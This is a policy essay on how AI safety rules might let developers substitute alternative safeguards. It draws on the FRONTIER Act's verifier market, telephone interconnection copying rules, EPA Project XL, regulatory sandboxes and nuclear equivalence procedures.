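On 19 November 2026 Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act, which mainly changes how the bill treats state law. The July version would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting, and its sponsors' summary named the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of what it targeted. The revision would preserve state laws that protect people more than the federal act does, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), which adds that the full text is not yet out. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) cites a Politico report that the revision also adds audits for AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte has not signed on to the changes, and Trahan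 may go ahead without him.

The revision would make developers somewhat more likely to face a prescribed measure they want to replace, because an IVO's approval under federal law wouldn't excuse them from a stricter state requirement. Courts might also have to decide what "more protective" means, because a state law that requires one particular safeguard looks stricter than a federal rule that accepts any adequate one. The state law would protect people less, though, if it stopped developers from using a better safeguard.

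On the same day, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of a rival bill, the SAFE AI Act. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes mandatory safety frameworks, outside checks, civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models, again with room for stronger state laws. The sponsors are still collecting comments on the text and have not published it, so it is not yet clear how much freedom the bill would give developers to substitute their own measures.

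Neither plan is close to becoming law. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse. Democrats will then control both chambers, but Wiblin notes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that an AI bill would still need 60 votes in the Senate and that the president could veto it.

Anthropic has circulated a draft bill, summarised in Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), that would also have developers write and publish their safety plans. Evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce would regularly review the plans. The government could block a model only by persuading a federal judge that it posed a near-term risk of catastrophe, so a developer would be unlikely to lose a model just because officials disliked an unusual safeguard. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since proposed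 more prescriptive rules. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that his outline of 30 November includes safety thresholds that companies would have to meet before advancing their models further. Developers would remain free to choose their methods only if those thresholds specified results.

### Verifiers that compete for clients

IVOs are based on "regulatory markets" for AI, a proposal by Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. The government sets an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate, and licenses private regulators to achieve it. Companies must hire one of these regulators but can choose which. The regulators compete to find cheaper and better ways of achieving the outcome, and the government checks that they do. This appeals to a developer with an unconventional safeguard because approval doesn't depend on a single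 official's opinion. If one verifier doesn't understand the method, another might.

A developer with a bad safeguard can also shop around for a verifier. King expects reputation to keep verifiers honest, since no developer wants one that is slow, incompetent or expensive. But a thorough verifier will often be slow and expensive, and a developer may value leniency more than competence.

The economists Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole studied this kind of choice in *A Model of Forum Shopping* (2006). In their model, the owner of a technology wants users to adopt it, but users don't know how good it is. The owner chooses a certifier, which learns the technology's quality and decides whether to endorse it. Certifiers differ in how much weight they give to the owner's interests. A friendlier certifier endorses more often, so its endorsement is weaker evidence of quality. The owner therefore chooses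 the friendliest certifier that users will still believe.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows how lenient that can be. Let the technology's value to users be *a* + *b*, where everyone knows *a*, and *b* is equally likely to be anything between −10 and 10. A certifier with cutoff *k* endorses the technology if *b* is at least *k*, so the average *b* among endorsed technologies is (*k* + 10)/2. Users adopt an endorsed technology only if

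*a* + (*k* + 10)/2 ≥ 0

If *a* is −2, the owner can choose a certifier with a cutoff as low as −6. That certifier endorses 80 percent of technologies, and half of those leave users worse off. A certifier that cared only about users would set the cutoff at 2 and endorse 40 percent. If users are more sceptical, with *a* at −6, the owner needs a certifier with a cutoff of at least 2. Owners of less attractive technologies therefore choose stricter certifiers or, in the full model, win users over with concessions such as lower licence fees.

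In the model, only users' scepticism restrains the owner. Scepticism would do less to restrain an AI developer choosing an IVO, because the developer needs an IVO to comply with the law, whether or not anyone believes the IVO's reports. Much of the harm from a catastrophe would also fall on people who never bought the product and so could not put pressure on the developer by refusing to buy it. The licensing rules therefore have to provide the restraint that users cannot. In the model's terms, the government sets a minimum *k*, and developers who want leniency will choose the licensed IVO closest to that minimum.

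The FRONTIER Act has several rules that would keep the minimum standard from falling. An IVO must demonstrate its independence from the AI industry to get a licence. It sends its reports directly to the Under Secretary, so a developer can't hide a bad one, and the developer must publish a redacted copy. The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment to reproduce an IVO's findings, which is probably the best protection against leniency if the office has enough staff to use it. The Government Accountability Office would also report to Congress every year on the market and on how independent the IVOs are.

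The financial rules are weaker. A developer may not make a compliance auditor's pay depend on the audit's result, but the bill has no such ban for IVOs and leaves conflicts of interest largely to the regulations. It also does not restrict a developer from dismissing an IVO after a critical report. An IVO is immune from lawsuits over catastrophes unless its wilful misconduct causes death or serious injury. This immunity reduces an IVO's incentive to avoid novel safeguards, but also its incentive to be careful.

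A field experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that these details matter a lot. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013) that auditors became about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit when they were instead assigned at random, drew a fixed fee from a central pool, and knew that someone might repeat their measurements. The factories also cut their emissions. Measuring smoke is much easier than judging an AI safety plan, so repeat checks would catch fewer lenient IVOs. Random assignment and central payment would be easier to apply to them, but random assignment would end the competition for clients that Hadfield and Clark wanted.

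The market for IVOs would also be tiny. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on a different proposal that relies on private assessors, counts roughly five frontier developers and suggests that government-run assessment could be faster and more independent. An IVO that lost one of five clients would lose a fifth of its possible market, and the government might hesitate to revoke a licence if few other IVOs could take over the work. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that the government should do this work first and hand it over gradually, because no private market for it exists yet. Under the FRONTIER Act, the duty to hire an IVO begins only a year after the Under Secretary licenses one with room for clients, so the duty would never begin if no applicant passed the "every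 element" test.

A single government assessor would stop developers from shopping around for a lenient one, but a developer whose safer measure was wrongly rejected could not try another assessor. Letting developers seek a second opinion, but requiring them to disclose the earlier rejection, would keep most of the benefits of both systems. The July text does not require this disclosure, though the regulations could.

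### State safe harbours and ISO/IEC 42001

A few states reward companies for following a recognised risk-management framework but don't require them to adopt one. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, mainly bans building or using AI with certain harmful intentions, such as inciting self-harm or discriminating unlawfully. A company is not liable for a violation it discovers through internal review if it "substantially complies" with the generative AI profile from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) or another recognised framework for AI risk.

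The act doesn't define substantial compliance. Texas courts generally use the phrase to mean meeting a law's essential requirements, and they excuse a deviation that doesn't seriously hinder the law's purpose. That reading suits the NIST profile, which suggests more than 200 actions for 12 kinds of risk and isn't meant as a checklist. A company would almost certainly keep its protection if it replaced one suggested test with a better one, but probably not if it completed all the paperwork and never tested its model, even if it had followed most of the list. The protection depends on how important the missing part is, and a company can't be sure how a court will judge that until it has been sued. The protection also does little for a frontier developer, because few of its safety decisions come close to the intentional misconduct that the act bans.

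Colorado's 2024 AI act offered a broader defence. A company that found and fixed a violation could defend itself by showing that it otherwise complied with NIST's framework and the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, or with a substantially equivalent or stricter framework. The act's main duties never took effect, and in 2026 the legislature replaced it with a narrower act that centres on telling people about automated decisions, explaining unfavourable ones and offering human review. The new act drops both the required risk-management programme and the defence for companies that follow a recognised framework.

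ISO/IEC 42001 remains relevant because companies can get certified to it, and it plausibly counts as a recognised framework in Texas. It sets out how an organisation should manage its AI systems, and it combines a fixed process with a free choice of measures more explicitly than any of the statutes. To be certified, a company must meet all the requirements in the main clauses, such as assessing risks, auditing itself and correcting what goes wrong. An annex lists 38 controls on matters such as data quality, impact assessment and information for users. The company compares its own safeguards with the list and writes a "statement of applicability" explaining why it included or excluded each control. It may also add its own controls.

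For example, a company that uses another firm's model and does no training itself might exclude a control on acquiring training data. A company with a better safeguard could exclude the listed control, add its own and explain the change in the same document. It has to show that its risk assessment supports the choice, but not that the substitute is at least as safe. The company chooses and pays the certification auditor who checks this reasoning, so the worry about lenient verifiers applies here too.

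## Negotiated exceptions and who may copy them

A regulator can keep a bundle of safety standards in force for everyone and still negotiate exceptions with individual firms. It might, for example, let an AI developer skip a required test in return for stronger protection of the model's weights. Other developers will soon want the same exception, and the regulator must then decide whether they can have it without strengthening their own protection. American telephone regulators and courts argued over much the same question from 1996 to 2006.

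### The pick-and-choose rule of 1996

Until the 1990s most Americans could buy local telephone service from only one company. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 ended these monopolies and required the established carriers to let new ones connect to their networks and rent parts of them. The two sides set prices and technical arrangements in an interconnection agreement, a contract that often was more than 500 pages long and took months to negotiate. If the talks failed, either side could ask the state's utility commission to arbitrate. The commission also had to approve each agreement, which then became public.

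Section 252(i) of the Act requires an established carrier to offer any service or piece of its network covered by an approved agreement to other carriers "upon the same terms and conditions". Congress did not make clear whether that meant the terms attached to that service or the terms of the whole contract. In August 1996 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone companies, chose the first reading. Under its rule, if an established carrier had agreed to rent out its lines cheaply because its partner accepted a high price for directory assistance, a second new carrier could take the cheap lines without the directory assistance.

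The FCC explained its choice in an order printed in the Federal Register (1996). It expected few new carriers to want somebody else's entire contract, because their networks, costs and business plans differed. Small carriers with little bargaining power could also benefit from terms that large long-distance companies had won. And if carriers had to copy whole contracts, an established carrier could insert what participants in the dispute came to call a "poison pill", a burdensome term about a service its first partner didn't need, included only to deter later carriers.

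The right to copy had four limits. The arrangement had to be technically feasible, and it could not cost the established carrier more than serving the original partner did. An agreement stayed open to copying only for a reasonable time. The copier also had to accept any terms "legitimately related" to the one it wanted, so it could not demand a five-year price for a three-year commitment or a bulk discount on a small order. Terms counted as related only if they concerned the same service and the established carrier proved the link to the state commission.

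Carriers that had already signed a contract also benefited, because they could claim any better price a rival later negotiated for the same service.

### Why the FCC changed its mind

The established carriers sued, and in 1997 the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit struck the rule down, reasoning that a carrier would hesitate to concede one term in exchange for another if every later arrival could claim the concession and give nothing back. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision in *AT&T Corp. v. Iowa Utilities Bd.* (1999). The justices thought it "eminently fair" to make a carrier that wants one term accept the whole agreement, but they upheld the FCC's rule because it followed the wording of the Act almost exactly. They left it to the FCC to judge whether the rule hindered bargaining.

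Suppose an established carrier gives up $1 million by renting lines cheaply to a new carrier, which in return makes a commitment worth $1.5 million, such as buying another service for five years. The established carrier gains $500,000. If even one other carrier can claim the cheap lines without the commitment, the established carrier gives up $2 million to gain $1.5 million, so it will not offer the deal. If the other carrier has to take the whole contract, it also makes the $1.5 million commitment, and the established carrier has no reason to fear copying.

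The FCC accepted this argument in July 2004. Its *Review of the Section 251 Unbundling Obligations of Incumbent Local Exchange Carriers* (2004) replaced the pick-and-choose rule with an all-or-nothing rule, under which a new carrier could copy an agreement only as a whole. The new rule applied to contracts already in force as well as future ones.

Most of the evidence for the change came from the established carriers. They testified that they seldom made significant concessions because they feared others would get the same benefits without any trade-off. BellSouth said a negotiation that should have taken days turned into a series of meetings, because its staff had to work out what others might copy and then draft terms to limit that risk. The FCC concluded that most contracts were largely standardised as a result.

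The "legitimately related" limit had also led to disputes. Established carriers accused the newcomers of cherry-picking, and the newcomers accused them of inventing links between terms to withhold the good ones. The FCC didn't decide who was right, but it thought the disputes were slowing everyone down.

Less predictably, some new carriers agreed with the established ones. In 2001 Mpower had asked the FCC to allow package deals that others could copy only as a whole, though it later withdrew the request. PAETEC expected new carriers with their own networks to get better deals without pick-and-choose. State commissions in Florida, New York and Ohio supported the change, while those in California, Iowa and Arizona worried about new carriers' bargaining power.

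Several new carriers proposed a narrower reform that would have kept the old rule but clarified which terms counted as related. The FCC refused, arguing that parties in a real negotiation trade concessions on separate matters. A carrier might accept a worse price for one service to get a better repair schedule for another. On this view, every term in a contract is related to every other, because each was agreed in exchange for the rest. By 2004 the FCC considered only whether two terms belonged to the same bargain, rather than whether they concerned the same service, which had been its test in 1996.

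### Poison pills and the dissents

The FCC also had to address its own earlier objections to an all-or-nothing rule. It had predicted in 1996 that few carriers would want a whole contract, but many did. Of Verizon's 3,687 agreements in force, 41 percent were copies of existing ones. Of the 477 agreements SBC signed in the year to September 2003, 59 percent adopted either its model contract or another carrier's contract in full. BellSouth reported that a significant minority of its 496 agreements, about 23 percent, involved some picking and choosing.

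The FCC said that it had found no evidence of poison pills in eight years. This is a weak argument, because a poison pill would have achieved little under the old pick-and-choose rule, which let a carrier copy the other terms and leave that one out. The FCC conceded that the rule had probably deterred poison pills to some extent. It replied that established carriers would still have had some reason to use them, because so many carriers copied whole contracts anyway.

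The FCC's better answer was the other protections against discrimination. State commissions could reject an agreement that discriminated against outsiders, and the FCC announced that it would treat a burdensome term as discriminatory if it had no reasonable relationship to the new carrier's operations. That test would catch a crude poison pill but might miss a subtle one. LecStar, a small carrier, complained that some contracts already offered discounts only at volumes that large carriers could reach. The FCC allowed such discounts as long as the volume itself was not discriminatory, which is hard to determine.

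Three of the five commissioners fully supported the change, according to the FCC (2004) press release. One of them, Abernathy (2004), argued in *Separate Statement of Commissioner Kathleen Q. Abernathy* that a new rule could only improve matters because there were almost no genuine deals under the old one. She also wrote that copiers should have to take "the bitter with the sweet".

The fourth, Copps, argued in *Statement of Commissioner Michael J. Copps, Dissenting* that the FCC had misdiagnosed the problem. A new carrier had to buy from the only wholesaler in the market, which was also its strongest competitor for customers. That wholesaler therefore had little reason to offer a good deal under either rule. Copps predicted that the change would mostly raise the cost of contracts for small carriers.

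The fifth commissioner, Jonathan Adelstein, took a middle position. In *Separate Statement of Commissioner Jonathan S. Adelstein*, he observed that pick-and-choose seemed to influence nearly every negotiation, even when nobody invoked it, which explains how a rule that many carriers ignored could still have discouraged concessions. He supported all-or-nothing copying for negotiated contracts but wanted new carriers to be able to pick single terms that a state commission had settled in arbitration. Nobody had traded anything for those terms, so copying them separately would not undo a bargain. The FCC answered that the Act did not make this distinction and that two sets of rules would be hard to run. Adelstein's distinction still seems sound, and the FCC's own reasoning about trade-offs supports it.

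The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit upheld the all-or-nothing rule in *New Edge Network, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* (2006), finding the Act ambiguous and the FCC's new reading permissible. New carriers had complained that the evidence came from self-serving companies. The court replied that their own evidence was just as self-serving, and that several state commissions and two new carriers had backed the change. It declined to consider which rule was the better policy. At the time, courts deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. The Supreme Court abandoned that doctrine in 2024, so an American agency would now find it harder to reverse itself in this way.

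### What happened to the contracts

The FCC expected the all-or-nothing rule to produce more contracts tailored to individual carriers. Nobody seems to have published a study comparing contracts signed before and after 2004, so it is unclear whether this happened. *FCC Revokes the “Pick-and-Choose” Rule and Implements the “All-or-Nothing” Rule* (2004), by lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine who represented new carriers, described the change as a political victory for the established carriers that was unlikely to make much practical difference. Many new carriers had already been copying whole contracts, and those that tried to pick single terms often met resistance.

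*The Importance of Section 252 to Competition and the Public Interest* (Gillan, 2015) reports that new carriers in Florida had obtained 87 percent of their agreements since 1999 by copying an existing one. Gillan is a consultant who has testified for new carriers. His figure also combines years under both rules, so it cannot show the effect of the change. But about two thirds of the period came after the change, and a large increase in tailored contracts would have lowered the share, so the figure fits the lawyers' prediction better than the FCC's hopes.

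Gillan also describes a problem that neither rule solves, which is that rivals cannot copy a contract, in part or in full, if they have never seen it. Verizon had at least eleven agreements in California for exchanging internet-based voice calls, which it kept confidential and had not filed with the state. The whole system may now be ending, since the FCC proposed in October 2025 to eliminate, by 31 December 2028, the established carriers' special duties to connect their rivals.

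### How far the comparison reaches

The FCC's decision offers little support as a precedent for mandatory AI bundles. The telephone rule restricted only the copying of existing contracts. A new carrier that disliked one term could still negotiate its own contract and go to arbitration if the talks failed. The FCC adopted the rule to encourage more of these individual deals. A mandatory AI bundle with no exceptions prevents such deals, because a developer with a safer alternative has nobody to negotiate with.

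The closest AI equivalent would be a bundle of standards to which any developer could negotiate exceptions with the regulator. Other developers could copy an exception only together with all its conditions, or negotiate their own. The FCC's reasoning applies well here. A regulator that lets one developer skip a test in return for better security will regret it if ten others can skip the test without improving their security. If the regulator expects this, it will refuse the first developer too, and every developer will have to adopt the whole bundle.

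Copying safety terms is riskier than copying price terms, however, because the effect of a safety exception depends on the system that uses it. A discount on a telephone line costs the established carrier about the same whoever receives it. Suppose skipping the test raises the first developer's residual risk by 4 and the extra security lowers it by 6, so the public gains 2. A second developer accepts every condition of the same deal, but its model is less predictable, so skipping the test raises its risk by 9 and the deal leaves the public worse off by 3.

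The old telephone rules offer a partial remedy. A new carrier could copy a term only if serving the new carrier cost the established carrier no more than serving the original partner. An AI regulator could similarly require a developer copying an exception to show that its use would be no more dangerous than the first developer's. This risk comparison would be harder to prove than a cost comparison, and the second developer would have to pay for some testing, but it would usually need less evidence than the first did.

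The two cases also differ in who might want to write a poison pill. An established telephone carrier competed with the companies asking for its terms, whereas a safety regulator does not compete with developers. But a large developer negotiating an exception might accept, or even suggest, a condition that its smaller rivals could not afford, such as a security team of several hundred people. A regulator could adapt the FCC's test by asking whether each condition is reasonably related to the risk that the exception creates. If a smaller security team would control that risk just as well, the regulator could require a level of protection instead of a number of staff.

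Adelstein's distinction would matter here too. If a regulator accepts an alternative safeguard purely because tests show that it works, other developers could adopt that safeguard by itself, provided that it also works in their systems. They should have to copy the whole deal only if the regulator agreed to more risk in one place in return for less in another.

### Project XL

The U.S. Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tried negotiated exceptions on a larger scale with Project XL, which ran from 1995 to 2002. A company could ask for relief from particular environmental rules if it promised better results than the rules would have produced. One of the best-known agreements covered Intel's chip factory in Chandler, Arizona. Chipmakers often change their production processes, and a change could require a new review of the factory's air permit. In 1996 regulators agreed to let Intel make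 such changes without a new review as long as the whole site stayed below fixed emission limits.

The Clinton administration set a target of 50 projects. Two years after the launch, the EPA had signed only three agreements, and it reached about 50 only around the end of 2000. Allen Blackman and Janice Mazurek surveyed 11 of the projects in *The Cost of Developing Site-Specific Environmental Regulations* and found that reaching an agreement cost more than $450,000 per firm on average. They traced most of the cost to the firms' dealings with the EPA, not to the talks with local residents and environmental groups that many observers blamed.

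Broad and complex proposals cost the most to negotiate, so Project XL favoured large companies that could afford the process and discouraged the inventive proposals that the EPA most wanted. Like the fee in the earlier invented example, real application costs can evidently deter firms, even when the agency running the scheme wants it to succeed.

Besides money, legal risk was an obstacle, because Congress had never given the EPA general authority to waive environmental statutes. People involved joked that if a project wasn't illegal, it wasn't XL. A company could keep every promise in its agreement and still be sued by a third party for breaking the underlying law. The EPA and the companies also disagreed about what counted as better results. 3M dropped a proposal for its plant in Hutchinson, Minnesota, after the two sides couldn't agree on how the company would guarantee such results. An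 AI regulator could avoid both problems if the legislature gave it clear power to grant exceptions and specified what a developer must show to get one.

Other companies had no right to copy an XL agreement. The EPA hoped to turn successful experiments into general rules, but this took a long time. In 1999 it let three New England universities manage their laboratory waste under their own plans, because the normal rules suited factories better than teaching laboratories. In 2008 it offered a similar option to universities across the country. A university that takes the option at a site must follow all the alternative rules in every laboratory it owns there. This is close to the FCC's solution, in which others may copy an exception only along with its safeguards.

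### AI sandboxes in the European Union

A regulatory sandbox lets a company test a new product for a limited time under a regulator's supervision. The British financial regulator opened the first one in 2016, and many countries have since copied the idea. Regulators disagree about whether to relax any rules inside a sandbox (Ahern, 2025, *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*).

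The EU's AI Act, as passed in 2024, required every member state to set up an AI sandbox by 2 August 2026. These sandboxes are mainly for companies preparing high-risk systems for the market. The authorities that run them can't waive the Act's requirements, but a company that keeps to its agreed testing plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith will not be fined under the Act for an infringement. The company remains liable for any damage it causes.

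A company leaving the sandbox can obtain a report on what it did there. Assessors must take the report into account favourably, but it does not create a presumption of conformity. Ahern therefore suspects that many companies will prefer to follow a harmonised standard, which does. That is probably right for companies with conventional products, but a company with a safer alternative to a standard has more reason to use the sandbox. Because the standards are voluntary, it needs no waiver. It does need evidence that its design meets the Act, and the report could supply some.

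Other companies will struggle to benefit from that evidence. The reports stay confidential unless both the company and the authority agree to publish them, so a rival may never learn that an authority looked favourably on a new safeguard. Ahern notes that sandboxes take up a lot of regulators' time and directly help only the firms that take part. National authorities may also interpret the Act differently, which would tempt companies to apply wherever the interpretation suits them best.

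There is little evidence that sandboxes work. Studies of financial sandboxes have linked them to higher investment in young companies, while policymakers report mixed results for competition. Neither outcome is a measure of whether the products became safer.

### Sandboxes in Texas and Utah

Some American states go further than the EU and relax the law itself. The Texas act that protects companies following a recognised risk framework also creates a sandbox, where an approved company can test an AI system for up to 36 months without some of the licences or permissions it would normally need. The state can't punish the company for breaking a waived rule, but the act's own bans still apply.

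Utah negotiates with companies one at a time. Under its AI act of 2024, a company can sign a "regulatory mitigation agreement" with the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and any other state agency involved. The agreement can reduce fines, give the company time to correct a violation before the state imposes a penalty, and specify when the company must compensate users, but Utah cannot waive federal law. In exchange, the company accepts limits on its use of the system, such as on the number or type of users, and agrees to specific safeguards. The 2024 act allows agreements of up to 12 months with one extension of the same length.

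Utah had announced only a few agreements by early 2026. The first was with ElizaChat, which was developing a mental health chatbot for teenagers. Such a company risks breaking the laws that reserve therapy for licensed professionals, even if its chatbot is safe. In January 2026 the state announced an agreement with Doctronic, whose AI system can renew prescriptions for many common medicines without a doctor's approval. Doctors must first review 250 renewals in each class of medicine, and the system may not renew some riskier drugs, such as opioids.

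Utah's act gives other companies no right to the terms that Doctronic obtained, so a rival has to apply and negotiate its own agreement. With so few agreements, the office can examine each applicant closely, but negotiating separately would become a serious obstacle if hundreds of companies wanted one. Letting rivals copy only the permission to renew prescriptions would be reckless, because nobody would know how often their systems made mistakes until patients came to harm. Letting them copy the whole agreement would be much safer. Doctors would have to review each rival's first 250 renewals, and would probably notice if its system was clearly worse than Doctronic's. A sample of that size could still miss rare errors. If a mistake occurred once in 1,000 renewals, there would be a 78 percent chance that none of the 250 contained it.

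## Replacing a required measure by proving equal safety

A developer with a better safeguard may only need the regulator to accept that it is at least as safe as the required one, without negotiating a deal. This is a finding of equivalence. Nuclear operators, aircraft makers, carmakers and companies that handle card payments can ask for something like this, though the tests they have to pass differ considerably.

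### The steps of an equivalence procedure

Suppose a rule requires a model to refuse 95 percent of a list of dangerous questions, and a developer wants to use safe-completion training instead. The developer first names the exact requirement it wants to replace, so the other requirements stay in force. It then states the requirement's purpose. A harmless partial answer might serve the purpose if it is to keep dangerous information from users, but no substitute can if the purpose is to make the model refuse. A purpose as broad as "protecting the public" would allow almost any substitute, and nobody could test whether the substitute achieved it.

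Next, the developer describes the replacement in enough detail for someone else to check it, and identifies any other safeguards that relied on the old measure. For instance, a monitoring system that spots malicious users by counting refusals would stop working if the model no longer refused.

The developer then compares the residual risk of the two options. Op den Camp and de Gelder (2025), in *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems*, explain how to estimate this risk for self-driving vehicles. For each situation on the road, engineers multiply how often it occurs (*e*), the chance that it ends in a crash (*p*) and the harm the crash would do (*h*), then add up the results:

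*R* = Σ *e* × *p* × *h*

The regulator must also choose what to compare the result with. Op den Camp and de Gelder describe one principle that requires an automated vehicle to cause fewer injuries and deaths than a modern car with a human driver, and another that requires a new system to be at least as good overall as the existing one. Both principles apply to overall safety, so a system may do worse in some situations if it does better in others.

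Finally, the developer gets approval and monitors the replacement in use. The comparison is a prediction, so the approval should specify what evidence would lead to its withdrawal. Recital (f) of the EU's code of practice accepts the general idea of achieving equal safety by other means but contains none of these steps.

### Engineering codes for nuclear reactors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has one of the most developed procedures for replacing a required measure with an equally safe one. It requires operators of water-cooled reactors to follow American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) codes for the design, inspection and testing of vessels, pipes, pumps and valves. ASME revises the codes regularly, and operators have to move to newer editions at set intervals.

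eCFR's *Codes and standards*, as in force on 20 July 2026, lets an operator use part of a newer edition if the operator meets all the related requirements of that edition and gets the NRC's approval. Adopting the whole of the latest recognised edition at the start of an interval is easier because it needs no approval.

The regulation doesn't define "related", but it does settle some cases. An operator may switch at any time to the latest version of Appendix VIII, which covers the tests that ultrasonic inspection methods and inspectors must pass. But it must then also use a related passage on ultrasonic examination from the same edition. In other cases, the operator and the NRC have to work out what is related.

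Paragraph (z) of the regulation, 10 CFR 50.55a, lets an operator use an alternative to what the code requires, even one that appears in no edition of the code. The operator must show either that the alternative provides "an acceptable level of quality and safety", or that following the code would cause hardship or unusual difficulty without a compensating increase in quality and safety. It must also get authorisation before using the alternative.

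Neither ground requires equal safety, so an alternative can be slightly less safe than the code and still be acceptable. Under the hardship ground, the NRC explicitly weighs safety against burden. A third provision covers requirements that a plant cannot practically meet, such as inspecting a weld that inspectors can't reach. The NRC may then grant relief and impose a different requirement.

The NRC also relaxes the procedure for less important equipment. For pumps and valves outside the three main safety classes, an operator may depart from the testing code without prior approval if it documents why the result is acceptable and keeps the record available for inspection.

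A long-running alternative to the standard inspection schedule for reactor vessels shows how the NRC judges such proposals. The ASME code calls for ultrasonic inspection of the main vessel welds about every ten years. Owners of American pressurised-water reactors proposed inspecting them every 20 years instead, because inspections exposed workers to radiation, required them to lift heavy equipment out of the vessel, and had revealed few flaws that mattered. The owners' engineers simulated crack growth in three reactors that represented the main American designs. They calculated that the longer interval would raise the frequency of a large early release of radioactivity by less than one in ten million per reactor-year, which the NRC treats as a very small increase.

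The NRC accepted the analysis in 2008 and has since authorised the longer interval plant by plant. Each operator must show that the analysis fits its own vessel, including how brittle radiation has made the steel and what earlier inspections found. The owners also staggered the remaining inspections across the country so that new evidence keeps arriving. The NRC accepted a calculated increase in risk in return for lower costs and less radiation for workers. This was a reasonable trade, but it did not strictly establish that the longer interval is equally safe.

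Approval can take months. According to the NRC, the owner of the Palisades plant in Michigan filed a request under the first ground in July 2025 and was still supplementing it in late February 2026. Some requests concern central parts of the code, such as one operator's request for an alternative to the rules for removing or mitigating defects. In urgent cases, such as a repair during a shutdown, NRC staff can authorise an alternative orally and write up their reasons afterwards. According to National Law Review's *NRC Amends and Expands NEPA Categorical Exclusions for Routine Licensing Actions*, a rule change in April 2026 reduced one source of delay, because requests for alternatives to the codes no longer normally need an environmental assessment.

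The NRC has been rewriting its regulations under a presidential order of May 2025. Its July 2026 proposal, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, would extend paragraph (z) to every requirement in the section on codes and keep both grounds as they are. A separate provision would let applicants propose their own risk-informed or performance-based criteria in place of prescriptive ones. Public comments were due by 31 August, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026). The NRC completed its first major change to reactor regulations under the order with a separate rule that lets applicants reuse government test data.

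More freedom to propose alternatives means more work for the people who judge them. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports unusually high staff losses at the NRC and a White House budget plan to cut nearly 200 more full-time posts. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the agency had lost its most experienced people and that interns and fellows would replace them. An inexperienced reviewer might reject a sound alternative or approve a bad one, and the wording of paragraph (z) can't prevent either mistake.

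### Newer accident assumptions, in whole or in part

The NRC also lets operators adopt part of a newer set of assumptions about accidents. Engineers design a plant's defences around a "source term", an assumption about how much radioactive material escapes from a damaged core, in what chemical form and how quickly. Most older American plants relied on a source term from 1962, which assumed that the material escaped all at once. Research published in 1995 described a more realistic release, in which the material escapes over time.

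The NRC decided that the old assumption was still safe enough, so it made the new one optional. During drafting, NRC staff changed the wording so that an operator would have to redo only the accident analyses that its change affected (NRC, 1998). The NRC's *Use of Alternative Source Terms at Operating Reactors* (1999) then allowed operators to switch voluntarily. The agency explains how in Regulatory Guide 1.183, first issued in 2000 and revised in 2023. The latest draft revision is the NRC's *Alternative Radiological Source Terms for Evaluating Design-Basis Accidents at Nuclear Power Reactors* (2026).

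An operator that chooses full implementation replaces the old source term throughout the plant's safety analysis. It must at least recalculate the worst case, a loss of cooling in which much of the core melts. After that, it can usually apply the new assumptions to further changes without seeking approval again.

Selective implementation uses only some features of the new source term, or applies it to only some analyses. If radioactive material takes longer to emerge, for instance, a valve that seals the containment building can close more slowly. The draft guide suggests that an operator might extend the closing time of certain dampers from 2.5 to 5 seconds without recalculating radiation doses. But pressure in the building will have risen further by then, so the operator may need to check that the dampers can still close against it and that the ducts behind them can withstand the stress.

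Delaying the sprays that cool the containment building would affect much more. The operator might have to recalculate the radiation doses, the pressure and temperature in the building, the chemistry of the water that collects at the bottom, and the order in which emergency generators take on their loads. The work required depends on what the change affects, and tracing those effects is often a better way to identify linked requirements than using a fixed list.

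The approval covers only what the operator asked for. An operator with approval for the new timing can apply it to other valves but can't use it to redo the worst-case analysis. The operator must also give a technical justification for mixing assumptions from different revisions of the guide, because the NRC assessed each revision separately.

An operator could still pick only the assumptions that let it relax its defences. Under the draft guide, operators should therefore show that safety margins are still sufficient and that several independent layers of protection remain. They should check, among other things, that one cause can't disable several safeguards and that the plant doesn't rely too heavily on procedures to compensate for weaker equipment. Such checks would catch the replacement safeguard in the earlier example, which looked better on its own but failed together with a neighbouring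 safeguard.

Because the 1999 rule was meant to save money without reducing the plant's safety margin, it is weak evidence that equivalence procedures lead to safer measures. It is good evidence, though, that a regulator can manage partial adoption in a tightly connected system.

### Aircraft, cars and payment cards

American aircraft law comes closer to a strict equivalence test. A new design must meet every applicable airworthiness provision or compensate for any it misses with factors that provide an equivalent level of safety. Those factors can come from a different part of the aircraft. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) records its reasoning in a memo that later applicants can read, but each applicant needs its own finding of equivalent safety.

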